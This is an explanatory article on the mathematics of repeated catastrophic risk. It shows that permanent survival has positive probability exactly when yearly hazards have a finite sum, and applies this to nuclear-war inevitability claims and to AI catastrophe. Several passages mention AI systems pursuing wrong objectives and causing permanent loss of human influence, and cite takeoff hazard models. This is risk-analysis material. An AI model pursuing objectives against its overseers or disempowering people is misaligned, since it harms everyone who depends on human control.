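# When Survival Stays Possible Under a Declining Risk of Catastrophe: The Summability Condition

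## What does it mean to face the same risk again and again?

The summability condition is a result in elementary probability about a disaster, such as human extinction, that can happen only once, cannot be reversed, and has some chance of happening each year. If the yearly chances add up to a finite total, and no single year makes the disaster certain, there is some chance that it never happens. If they add up without limit, it eventually happens with probability one.

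Most people who hear of a risk that recurs forever think only of the second case. Since 1960, writers have used it to argue that nuclear war is inevitable and, more recently, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must end in catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on how the yearly risk changes over time.

### Catastrophe and hazard

A catastrophe here is an event that can happen only once and cannot be undone. Extinction is the clearest example. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add two endpoints that can leave people alive: a collapse of civilization with no possible recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over where civilization is going. A war that kills hundreds of millions but leaves survivors able to rebuild does not count, because the survivors face the same risk again the next year. Permanent disempowerment is harder to date,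 since people might hand over authority gradually. It occurs in the period when people lose their last realistic way to take that authority back.

The hazard, written $h_t$, is the chance that the catastrophe happens in period $t$, given that it has not happened before. The periods can be years or centuries, but a hazard is meaningful only if its period is specified. For this reason, Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without giving a time span.

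The condition "given that it has not happened before" matters just as much. *Discrete Time Models*, Rodríguez's Princeton course notes, illustrates it with couples trying to conceive. The hazard in the fifth cycle is the chance of conceiving in that cycle among couples who did not conceive in the first four.

The hazard in one period, $h_t$, covers every way the catastrophe could happen in that period. For AI, this includes every developer, every deployed system and every user. Sienicki and Sienicki separate four pathways (systems pursuing the wrong objectives on their own, harmful human use, organizational failure, and competition that drives unsafe deployment), and all four count toward the same $h_t$. Suppose twenty laboratories each have a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If their failures are independent, the pooled hazard is $1 - 0.9995^{20}$, or 0.995%. If one shared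 flaw would bring down all twenty or none, it is only 0.05%. The pooled hazard can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, which is 1%.

When risks are pooled across actors, the total hazard can rise even as each actor becomes safer. If each laboratory's risk halves while the number of laboratories triples, the sum of their risks rises from 1% to 1.5%.

### The product formula

The survival probability, $S(T)$, is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by the end of period $T$. If 1,000 copies of the world face hazards of 10%, 20% and 5% in three successive periods, 900 survive the first period. The second removes a fifth of those 900, leaving 720, and the third removes a twentieth of the 720, leaving 684. So $S(3) = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 68.4\%$.

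The general derivation takes the same steps. Let $A_t$ be the event that period $t$ passes without catastrophe. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1).$$

Now treat "$A_1$ and $A_2$" as a single event and apply the same definition to it and $A_3$:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } A_3) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1 \text{ and } A_2).$$

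Repeating this up to period $T$ gives the chain rule of probability. Each factor is the chance of getting through one period given survival of all the earlier ones, and by the definition of the hazard that chance is $1 - h_t$. Therefore

$$S(T) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T).$$

The calculation does not assume that the periods are independent. People often think it does because they first learn to multiply probabilities with coins and dice, where the multiplication relies on independence. Here, we can multiply because each period's hazard is conditional on surviving the earlier periods. If events in one period change the odds in the next, the next period's hazard already includes that change.

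The cumulative hazard is the sum $h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_T$ or, in continuous time, the area under the hazard curve. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, describes it as "the sum of the risks you face". It can exceed one, so it is not a probability.

### A constant hazard

If the hazard is the same number $h$ in every period, the product collapses to

$$S(T) = (1-h)^T.$$

With a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of survival is 36.6% after 100 years and 0.7% after 500. The chance of catastrophe in the first century is 63.4%, even though the cumulative hazard (the sum of the yearly risks) is exactly 1, because each year's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The second year adds 1% of 99% to the total chance of catastrophe, and the hundredth adds 1% of about 37%.

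| Years | Survival at 0.1% a year | Survival at 1% a year | Survival at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |

Cutting the hazard tenfold makes survival decline about ten times more slowly, so the chance of surviving a thousand years at 0.1% a year is about the same as the chance of surviving a hundred years at 1%. That is a very large gain for anyone alive today, but the probability of survival still approaches zero. It drops below any target above zero once $T$ exceeds $\ln(\text{target})/\ln(1-h)$. At 1% a year, it is less than one in a million after 1,375 years.

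People who warn about nuclear war often use this calculation. Hellman puts the risk that nuclear deterrence fails at around 1% a year and concludes that a child born now is more likely than not to experience a nuclear war in an 85-year life. The formula gives a 57% chance. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) reports that the physicist David Gross, who prefers 2% a year, told an audience of young scientists that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years". His arithmetic is right, since $0.98^{34}$ is 50.3%. In an interview earlier the same year, Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*, Gross mistakenly gave about 35 years as the mean lifetime. At a constant 2% the mean wait is 50 years, and 34 or 35 is the median.

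In that interview Gross compared the risk of war to the radioactive decay of an atom. The hazard of decay is constant, because an atom a billion years old is exactly as likely to decay in the next hour as a new one. But the comparison leaves out everything that might raise or lower a society's hazard, such as signing a treaty or learning from a narrow escape.

### How the arithmetic became a prophecy

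In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye traces the idea to C. P. Snow, the British scientist and novelist, who in 1960 called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Even a 99% chance of war within ten years would require a risk of about 37% every year.

Snow's argument was more conditional than the famous phrase suggests. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he appeals to "the certainty of statistical truth" and applies it to numbers of weapons. He argues that if enough states make enough of them, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness. His ten-year limit assumed no agreement to stop nuclear tests, an accelerating arms race and new countries joining in. He was combining risk across arsenals at least as much as compounding it over time, and he expected the number of weapons to grow.

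The argument that risk compounds over time is usually illustrated with coin flips. Nye reports that it is a favourite of people who want to abolish nuclear weapons. The chance of heads is 50% on one flip, but the chance of at least one head in ten flips is 99.9%. By the same reasoning, Nye continues, if every 40-year span carries a 1% risk of nuclear war, the risk over 8,000 years is 99%.

The coin figures are correct, but the last figure is wrong. There are 200 spans of 40 years in 8,000 years, and the chance of avoiding war in all of them is $0.99^{200}$, or 13.4%, so the chance of war is about 87%. Reaching 99% takes 459 such spans, or more than 18,000 years. Nye (2023) repeats the error in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*. The error doesn't undermine the argument, because with a constant hazard the probability of war still approaches 100% over time.

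Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had given the argument its most explicit form in 1985. He divided the world into two states, armed defence and global war, and supposed that global war had become an "absorbing state" in the nuclear age, which in probability theory means a state that a system can enter but never leave. *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* describes a game in which the player tosses a coin repeatedly and dies at the first head, and then Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six per pull and 97.4% within twenty pulls. Hellman argues that smaller odds only delay the death. He concludes that a third world war is certain unless humanity reaches another absorbing state, a world that has moved beyond war.

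Writers now make the same argument about AI. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared lasting control of superintelligent systems to perpetual motion and put the chance of building a "perpetual safety machine" close to zero. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne remind a critic that they are asking whether the goals of powerful AI systems could turn dangerous at some point over thousands of years.

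### Loaded dice

Nye objects that the coin comparison "assumes independent probabilities", whereas human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis frightened the leaders on both sides or taught them something.

He is surely right about the history, but dependence between years does not by itself defeat the argument. Suppose, for example, that a year has a 10% chance of a crisis as grave as the Cuban one, and that one such crisis in three ends in war, the lower end of the odds Kennedy reportedly gave. If a quiet first year carries no risk, the first year's hazard is 3.33%. Suppose also that the chance of war the next year is 0.5% after a crisis without war, because the crisis sobered everyone, and 1% after a quiet year.

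The two years now depend on each other in just the way Nye describes. Of the worlds that get through the first year, 6.9% have had a crisis and 93.1% have not, so the second hazard is a weighted average:

$$h_2 = 0.069 \times 0.5\% + 0.931 \times 1\% \approx 0.97\%.$$

The product formula gives $S(2) = 0.9667 \times 0.9903$, or 95.7%. Following the two histories separately gives $0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.995 + 0.9 \times 0.99$, which is also 95.7%. The formula still holds under dependence, which changes only the number that goes into it.

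Suppose next that the fear wears off, and after every scare the hazard climbs back to 1% and stays there until the next one. The years are still dependent, but the chance of survival still goes to zero. Nye's reply therefore depends on his passing remark that the right human choices can reduce the probabilities.

In a 1985 paper, Hellman writes that war is inevitable however small its probability, "so long as it stays bigger than zero", and that it makes no difference if the probability varies with time. The second claim is false as stated. In Nye's account, abolitionists reason similarly that because halving the risk every year never brings it to zero, the odds must turn against us. But Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated that a 1% annual risk that shrinks by a fifth every year adds up to only about 5% over all time, a figure Nye also quotes.

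In his later chapter, Hellman acknowledges that his model assumes a constant risk, even though he thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. He uses a constant rate because nobody can tell when the next such month will come. That is a fair reason to use an average over one lifetime, but not to extend it over thousands of years, because not knowing when the bad months will come is different from knowing that they will keep coming at the same rate.

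The same issue arose in a debate about humanity's long-term prospects. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee🔹 and Thorstad, 2023) splits a billion years into ten million centuries and applies the constant-hazard formula. It finds that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must be less than two in a million per century. A reader, Joe Benton, replied that the constant rate was what he disputed, since he gave substantial weight to a short dangerous period followed by a long safe one. Thorstad told another commenter that a falling hazard needs its own argument, given the common view that technology drives the risk and is advancing quickly.

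Both demands are reasonable, and they apply equally to anyone who says that disaster is only a matter of time. That conclusion requires the premise that the hazard does not fall, or does not fall fast enough. It does not follow just from facing a risk again and again, even one that never reaches zero.

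## Why is permanent survival possible exactly when the hazards have a finite sum?

A falling hazard prevents eventual catastrophe only if it falls fast enough, and "fast enough" has an exact meaning. The chance of permanent survival is the limit of $S(T)$ as $T$ grows, and if every hazard is below one,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} S(T) > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t < \infty .$$

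Mathematicians call hazards summable when their total is finite. The limit on the left always exists because $S(T)$ never rises as $T$ grows and never falls below zero.

Permanent survival also requires every hazard to be below one. If the first hazard is one and all the later ones are zero, the sum is finite, but nobody survives the first period. A hazard of 99.9% still leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving that period.

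It also matters that the catastrophe is permanent. *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses the same product of factors $1-h_t$, but its catastrophes only wipe out progress on a task, which then starts again. Suppose a task takes ten uninterrupted years and each year has a 10% chance of wiping out all progress. A single attempt succeeds 34.9% of the time. With restarts, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 18.7 years for a success, and the task is eventually completed with probability one. If the first catastrophe rules out any further attempt, the chance of completing the task stays at 34.9%.

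### When the sum is infinite

This half of the proof depends on the inequality $1-x \le e^{-x}$, which holds for every real number $x$. The line $1-x$ is tangent to the curve $e^{-x}$ at $x=0$, and because the curve bends upward everywhere, it stays on or above that line. At $x = 0.1$, for example, the two sides are 0.9 and about 0.905.

Now apply the inequality to each factor of the product formula:

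$$S(T) = (1-h_1)\cdots(1-h_T) \;\le\; e^{-h_1}\cdots e^{-h_T} = e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_T)}.$$

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which turns a product of survival chances into a sum of hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does $S(T)$. The chance of survival is below one in 22,000 when the hazards total 10, and below one in 485 million when they total 20.

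An event with probability zero can still be logically possible. For example, a fair coin could land heads on every flip forever, but the chance of that is zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) compares such outcomes using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In that system, doubling the rate of the flips squares the infinitesimal chance that all of them are heads. The theorem uses ordinary probability, in which both chances are zero.

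### When the sum is finite

The other half needs an inequality pointing the opposite way:

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n) \;\ge\; 1-(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_n).$$

The reason is that adding up hazards overcounts the losses. In the earlier example of 1,000 worlds facing hazards of 10%, 20% and 5%, the third hazard would destroy 50 worlds if all 1,000 were still there. But only 720 remain, so it destroys 36.

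The formal proof is by induction on the number of periods. With one period the two sides are equal. Suppose the inequality holds for $n$ periods, and write $P_n$ for the product and $H_n$ for the sum. Then

$$P_{n+1} = P_n(1-h_{n+1}) = P_n - P_n h_{n+1} \;\ge\; P_n - h_{n+1} \;\ge\; 1 - H_n - h_{n+1} = 1 - H_{n+1}.$$

The first "$\ge$" holds because $P_n$ is at most one, and the second follows from the assumption about $n$ periods. So the inequality extends from one period to two, from two to three, and so on to any number. Eberl and Paulson prove it the same way in *Infinite Products*, part of a library of machine-checked mathematics, and call it the Weierstrass product inequality.

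If all the hazards together total less than one, the proof is already finished, because $S(T)$ can never fall below one minus the total. If they total one or more, that bound is zero or negative and proves nothing. The way around this is to set the early periods aside. Since the total is finite, the sums $h_1 + \dots + h_T$ get as close to it as one likes, so there is some period $K$ after which the remaining hazards add up to a number $r$ below one. For every $T$ beyond $K$,

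$$S(T) = S(K)\,(1-h_{K+1})\cdots(1-h_T) \;\ge\; S(K)\,(1-r).$$

$S(K)$ is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. This is the only step that needs every hazard to be below one. The factor $1-r$ is also positive, and neither factor depends on $T$, so the survival probability stays above a fixed positive number forever, which completes the proof.

Suppose the first two hazards are 50% each and all the later ones together total 20%. The sum is 1.2, so the simple bound is useless. But a quarter of worlds survive the first two periods, and at least 80% of those survive everything afterwards, so the chance of permanent survival is at least 20%. Applying the exponential inequality to the later periods alone shows that the chance is at most 20.5%. Both bounds hold however the later risk is distributed across periods.

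*A product-sum lemma*, a short note by Balázs for probability students at the University of Bristol, proves the same result differently. It uses the fact that $1-x \ge e^{-2x}$ when $x$ is small enough, which includes any hazard up to 50%. If no hazard is larger than that, the probability of survival is at least $e^{-2\sum h_t}$, which is positive for any finite sum, however large. Balázs states the lemma only for hazards that tend to zero, but hazards with a finite sum always do.

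### How much survival a given total allows

Together, the two inequalities put the chance of survival in a range that depends only on the cumulative hazard:

$$1-\sum h_t \;\le\; S \;\le\; e^{-\sum h_t}.$$

The same bounds hold for any finite horizon if we sum the hazards only up to that horizon. The hazards of 10%, 20% and 5% total 0.35, so the probability of survival must lie between 65% and 70.5%, and its exact value is 68.4%.

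| Cumulative hazard | Survival is at least | Survival is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 5.0% |

The exact probability of survival within this range depends on how concentrated the risk is. With a cumulative hazard of 0.5, it is 50% if all the risk falls in one period and 60.6% if the risk is spread over 500 periods of 0.1% each.

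When every hazard is small, the upper bound is nearly exact. If no hazard exceeds $m$, the chance of survival is at least $e^{-\sum h_t/(1-m)}$. This follows because $1/(1-x) = 1 + x/(1-x)$, which is at most $e^{x/(1-x)}$ by the first inequality, and taking reciprocals gives $1-x \ge e^{-x/(1-x)}$. With hazards of at most 1% that total 3, the chance of survival is between 4.83% and 4.98%.

The bounds also show how much cumulative hazard, over all future time, is compatible with a given chance of permanent survival. A 90% chance requires a cumulative hazard of no more than 0.105, and keeping it to 0.1 is enough. A 50% chance requires no more than 0.693, and 0.5 is enough. A world with a 1% risk every year reaches 0.693 in about 69 years, after which any further risk rules out a 50% chance of permanent survival.

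### Continuous time

Risk doesn't really arrive in yearly instalments. If it runs continuously, the hazard becomes a rate, $\lambda(t)$, and the chance of catastrophe during a short stretch of length $dt$ is about $\lambda(t)\,dt$. So

$$S(t+dt) \approx S(t)\,\bigl(1-\lambda(t)\,dt\bigr).$$

Subtracting $S(t)$ from both sides, dividing by $dt$ and letting $dt$ shrink gives

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda(t)\,S(t).$$

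Dividing by $S(t)$ turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of $\ln S(t)$. Integrating from 0 to $T$, with $S(0)=1$, then gives

$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right).$$

In continuous time, the probability of surviving is $e$ to the minus the area under the hazard curve. The corresponding formula in discrete time gives only an upper bound, but it becomes exact as the periods shrink and the risk in each one approaches zero. Permanent survival therefore has a positive probability exactly when the total area is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this form of the condition in its economic model.

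*Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) defines the discrete cumulative hazard as the sum of $-\ln(1-h_t)$ instead of the sum of $h_t$, so that the two versions match exactly. The difference is slight for small hazards. A hazard of 1% contributes 0.01005 instead of 0.01.

Their subject, extreme old age, also shows that a life can have no maximum length and still be certain to end. They find that the risk of death levels off at around age 109 and is roughly constant after that. A constant rate sets no maximum age, because there is always some chance of surviving another year. But the area under it grows without limit, so everyone eventually dies. If the area stayed finite, some people would never die. Statisticians sometimes call that share of a population the cure fraction.

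Belzile and colleagues also describe a "wall of death", a hazard rate that climbs to infinity as a person approaches some finite age. That age is a limit on survival only if the area under the curve up to that age is infinite. An infinite area over a finite stretch of time is the continuous counterpart of a discrete hazard of one. The continuous theorem therefore requires the area over every finite stretch to be finite, just as the discrete theorem requires every hazard to be below one.

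Many survival models assume from the start that the area under the hazard curve is infinite. *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) derives the same criterion, and gets an infinite area by assuming a physical stimulus that nothing can negate and that never runs out. That assumption is sensible for a machine part under constant stress. But people who debate whether humanity can survive forever disagree about whether the danger ever runs out, so a model that assumes it never does can't settle the debate.

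### What changes the answer

A finite stretch of risk can't make permanent survival impossible unless some hazard in it equals one, because it otherwise just multiplies the final chance of survival by a positive factor. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, use this to show that a plan for indefinite survival can always tolerate a delay, because repeating one period's risk adds only one more factor. The factor for a finite stretch can still be tiny. A thousand years at 10% a year multiplies the chance of survival by about $10^{-46}$, which is practically zero.

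A finite period of safety doesn't make permanent survival possible either. If there is no risk for ten thousand years and then a 0.1% risk every year forever, catastrophe still happens with probability one.

Sandberg, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, distinguishes state risks, which last as long as the world stays in some condition, from transition risks, which the world faces once while passing from one condition to another. A transition with a 20% chance of catastrophe reduces the chance of permanent survival by a fifth, whether it comes in ten years or ten thousand, provided that its timing does not affect the size of its risk or the later hazards. One such transition cannot reduce the chance to zero, but an endless series of dangerous transitions will unless their risks have a finite sum.

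The length of a period makes no difference either. Ten years at 1% make a decade with a hazard of 9.56%, slightly less than 10%, so counting in decades gives a slightly smaller total. But the chance of surviving to the end of any given decade is the same either way, so its limit is too. By the theorem, the yearly and ten-yearly sums are therefore both finite or both infinite.

Sandberg and Armstrong go further and stretch or squeeze time itself until the risk per unit of it is constant. On a clock of that kind, a world with summable hazards lives through its entire infinite future in a finite time. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, has a similar measure called "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's hazard that would be as dangerous as the whole of the future:

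$$\text{years at risk} = \frac{\ln S(\infty)}{\ln(1-h_1)},$$

where $S(\infty)$ is the chance of permanent survival. In Garwin's example, where a 1% annual risk shrinks by a fifth every year, that chance is 95.1%. The years at risk come to just under five. Everything that could ever go wrong in that world is about as dangerous as five years at the starting level.

Eubanks also writes that the yearly chances of survival "must increase over time", which is right as a long-run tendency, but they need not increase every year. If the hazards have a finite sum and new inventions triple the hazard in some irregularly spaced years without ever raising it to one, the new sum is at most three times the old one, so permanent survival is still possible. The order of the hazards doesn't affect the chance of surviving forever. Moving the worst years from the beginning to the middle only changes the chance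 of being alive at particular dates along the way.

A finite sum requires the hazard to tend to zero. If the hazard kept returning to 1% or more forever, those periods alone would add up to an infinite total. If the hazards total 2, at most 200 periods can have a hazard of 1% or more, and at most 2,000 can have a hazard of 0.1% or more.

Hazards can fall towards zero and still have an infinite sum. For example, a world could face a 10% annual risk for 10 years, then 1% for 100 years, then 0.1% for 1,000 years, and so on, with each stage ten times safer per year and ten times longer than the last. The annual risk eventually falls below any positive level. But each stage adds exactly 1 to the cumulative hazard, so each one cuts the chance of survival to less than 37% of what it was. That chance is 34.9% after the first stage, 12.8% after the second and 4.7% after the third, and it keeps falling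 towards zero.

### The Borel-Cantelli lemmas

The summability condition is related to the two Borel-Cantelli lemmas, which Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli published in the early twentieth century. Both concern an infinite sequence of events. The first lemma is that if the events' probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of them happen. The second is that if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many happen. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Borel-Cantelli lemma* adds that the second lemma extends to some kinds of dependent events, but independence is the usual condition.

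We can illustrate the connection by tossing one biased coin per period, each independent of the others. The coin in period $t$ has a chance $h_t$ of landing heads, and the first head is the catastrophe. If the hazards have an infinite sum, the second lemma gives infinitely many heads, so a catastrophe occurs. If the sum is finite, the first lemma gives only finitely many heads, but even one is fatal. To show that there may be no heads at all, we need the extra step in the proof above, where we set aside the early periods and bounded the rest.

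Historical events are not independent of one another, as Nye's point about loaded dice makes clear. The events "catastrophe in year 1", "catastrophe in year 2" and so on are far from independent, because a catastrophe that can happen only once rules out all the others. Judged from the start, their probabilities therefore total at most one, and they total exactly one if the risk is a constant 1% a year. The first lemma does apply to these events, but it shows only that the catastrophe will not happen infinitely many times, which we already knew because it can happen only once.

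The theorem avoids the problem by adding up hazards, which are conditional on survival. *On the Application of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, by Chung and Erdős, recounts how Borel used such conditional probabilities in place of independence. He took the chance of each event given that none of the earlier ones had happened, and required those chances to have an infinite sum. Chung and Erdős find this condition too strict for many purposes. It is exactly the right condition for a one-time catastrophe, because those conditional chances are the hazards, and an infinite sum makes it certain that at least one of the events happens.

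The hazards must be conditional on survival so far. Suppose a coin is tossed once, before the first period. If it lands heads, a fatal event is due in every period, and if it lands tails, none ever comes. Before the toss, the chance that a fatal event will be due in any given period is 50%, so these chances have an infinite sum. But the chance of permanent survival is also 50%, because every period depends on the same toss. The first hazard is 50% and the rest are zero, since surviving the first period means the coin landed tails. The hazards therefore sum to 0.5, and the product formula correctly gives a 50% chance of surviving forever.

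## Which rates of decline are fast enough, and which are not?

A hazard that falls by a fixed percentage every period has a finite sum, however small the percentage. If the hazard is instead proportional to $1/t^p$, where $t$ counts the periods, the sum is finite only when the power $p$ is greater than one. When $p=1$, the hazard halves every time the elapsed time doubles and eventually drops below any positive level, but its sum is infinite, so catastrophe still happens with probability one.

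### Geometric decline

In a geometric decline, each hazard is the previous one times a fixed ratio $r$ between zero and one. The first $n$ hazards add up to

$$H_n = h_1 + h_1 r + h_1 r^2 + \dots + h_1 r^{n-1}.$$

Multiplying by $r$ moves every term one place along:

$$rH_n = h_1 r + h_1 r^2 + \dots + h_1 r^{n-1} + h_1 r^n.$$

Subtracting this from the first line leaves only $h_1$ and $h_1 r^n$, so $(1-r)H_n = h_1(1-r^n)$. As $n$ grows, $r^n$ goes to zero, and therefore

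$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t = \frac{h_1}{1-r}.$$

In Richard Garwin's example, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war shrinks by a fifth every year, so the hazards add up to $0.01/0.2$, or 5%. Nye traces the example to a roundtable that *Harper's Magazine* printed in June 1985. The 5% is the cumulative hazard, although Garwin called it the cumulative probability of war for all time. That probability is slightly lower, $1 - 0.99 \times 0.992 \times 0.9936 \times \cdots$, or about 4.89%.

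After $n$ years the remaining hazards add up to $0.05 \times 0.8^n$, so 89% of the total hazard falls within the first decade. The schedule is very demanding, because the annual risk of nuclear war would have to fall to about one in 5.6 million by year 50.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a much slower decline in his book *The Precipice*. In his example, the risk of extinction starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The hazards sum to $0.01/0.1$, or 10%, so by the bounds in the previous section the chance of permanent survival is between 90% and 90.48%. The exact chance is 90.4598%.

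Both examples contradict the abolitionists' argument that even halving the risk every year is not enough. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%, and the chance of never having a nuclear war is 98.0%. Even if the first year's risk were 50%, followed by 25%, 12.5% and so on, the chance would be 28.9%. Garwin's calculation contradicts the argument more directly than Nye's loaded dice does, because halving the risk every year is a faster decline than the one Garwin used.

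A finite sum makes permanent survival possible, but the chance can still be very small. Suppose the risk again starts at 1% a year but falls by only 1% of its current value each year. The hazards add up to 1, and the chance of permanent survival is 36.7%. If the risk falls by only 0.1% of its current value each year, the hazards add up to 10, and the chance is 0.004%.

In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) analyse this model for any starting probability and annual reduction. They find that reducing the risk by the same proportion each year always keeps the eventual probability of war below one, but that war is certain to happen eventually if the reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate.

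That second result follows from the theorem about products and sums, applied this time to the hazard itself. Suppose the annual risk starts at 1% and falls by 20% in the first year, 18% in the second, 16.2% in the third and so on, each reduction being nine tenths of the last. After many years the risk is

$$1\% \times 0.80 \times 0.82 \times 0.838 \times \cdots$$

The reductions add up to 2, which is finite, so the yearly risk doesn't go to zero. It levels off at about 0.12%, and a risk that stays at that level forever has an infinite sum. The risk would fall every year, and by almost 88% after a few decades, but a war would still be certain eventually.

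Geometric decline also appears in recent models of AI risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures safety knowledge on a logarithmic scale where each additional $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) halves all later hazards. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research adds 1.03 on this scale, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of AI capability by $e^{-1.03}$, or about 0.36.

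Suppose developers stopped increasing capability when the hazard rate was 10% a year, and safety research continued to reduce the hazard exponentially, at a continuous rate of 1.03 per year, forever. The total hazard would be the starting rate divided by the rate of decline, $0.1/1.03$, or about 0.097. This gives a 90.7% chance of permanent survival.

But in both papers' main scenarios, capability keeps rising and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, the period of rapid AI progress that the paper models. Even if growing knowledge reduces the risk from any given system geometrically, the hazard may not fall geometrically, because the systems are also becoming more capable.

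### Power-law decline

Permanent survival can remain possible even if the hazard falls by a smaller percentage each period. A post on the forum LessWrong, *you must on average be improving to not guarantee failure*, gives the example of hazards proportional to $1/t^2$. Such a hazard falls by 17% between periods 10 and 11, but by only 2% between periods 100 and 101 and 0.2% between periods 1,000 and 1,001. The percentage reductions also shrink in the example that levels off at 0.12%, but here they shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the hazard still goes to zero.

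The post asks whether an even slower improvement would do. The integral test answers this by comparing a sum with the area under a curve. Draw each hazard as a bar one unit wide, with its top at the height of a decreasing curve $f(x)$. If each bar extends to the right of its point on the curve, the bars cover at least the area under the curve. If we move them all one unit to the left, every bar after the first fits under the curve. So

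$$\int_1^{n+1} f(x)\,dx \;\le\; f(1)+f(2)+\dots+f(n) \;\le\; f(1) + \int_1^{n} f(x)\,dx.$$

The sum and the area are therefore both finite or both infinite. For $f(x)=1/x^p$ with $p$ different from one, the area is

$$\int_1^n \frac{dx}{x^p} = \frac{1-n^{1-p}}{p-1}.$$

When $p$ is greater than one, $n^{1-p}$ goes to zero and the area approaches $1/(p-1)$. When $p$ is less than one, $n^{1-p}$ and the area both grow without limit. At $p=1$ the area is $\ln n$, which also grows without limit, though very slowly. So power-law hazards are summable exactly when $p>1$. In that case, if the first hazard is $h_1$, their sum lies between $h_1/(p-1)$ and $h_1\,p/(p-1)$.

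Counting time in doublings makes the dividing line easier to see. Periods 201 to 400 are twice as many as periods 101 to 200, but each has only $1/2^p$ of the hazard of its counterpart in the earlier stretch, so the total hazard is about $2^{1-p}$ times as large. With $p=2$, each doubling of time carries about half the hazard of the one before, so the sum over all doublings is finite. With $p=1$, each doubling carries about the same hazard, so the probability of surviving forever is zero, as it is under a constant hazard.

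The logarithmic scale in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* lets us express the same condition in halvings of the hazard. If capability stays constant, one halving per doubling of elapsed time is a harmonic decline, which is too slow to make permanent survival possible. Two halvings per doubling correspond to $p=2$, which is fast enough. Any fixed rate above one halving per doubling is enough, so safety knowledge can accumulate more and more slowly and still make permanent survival possible.

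One power-law schedule allows an exact calculation without any calculus. Let $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, so that the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of getting through period $t$ is

$$1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{t(t+2)}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}.$$

In the product over all periods up to $T$, almost everything cancels:

$$S(T) = \left(\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{T}{T+1}\right)\left(\frac32\cdot\frac43\cdots\frac{T+2}{T+1}\right) = \frac{1}{T+1}\cdot\frac{T+2}{2}.$$

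This gives a survival chance of 3/4 after one period, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three. As $T$ grows, $(T+2)/(T+1)$ approaches one, so the chance of permanent survival is exactly one half. The hazards sum to $\pi^2/6 - 1$, or about 0.645, so the general bounds place that chance between 35.5% and 52.5%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a power law to show how faster technological growth could make survival impossible. In their example, technology raises the hazard in proportion to $(1+t)^k$, while safety measures that improve on a fixed timetable reduce it in proportion to $(1+t)^{-2}$. The hazard rate is therefore $(1+t)^{k-2}$. When $k$ is below one, the area under the hazard curve is $1/(1-k)$, and the chance of permanent survival is $e^{-1/(1-k)}$. This chance is 36.8% for $k=0$, 13.5% for $k=0.5$ and 0.005% for $k=0.9$, and it is zero once $k$ reaches one.

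The example is an exception to the paper's main argument that faster growth usually reduces long-run risk. It assumes that technology speeds up while safety measures do not. Under that assumption, a society could cross the boundary without noticing, because the hazard falls by 53% over each doubling of $1+t$ when $k=0.9$ and by 50% when $k=1$.

### Years at risk

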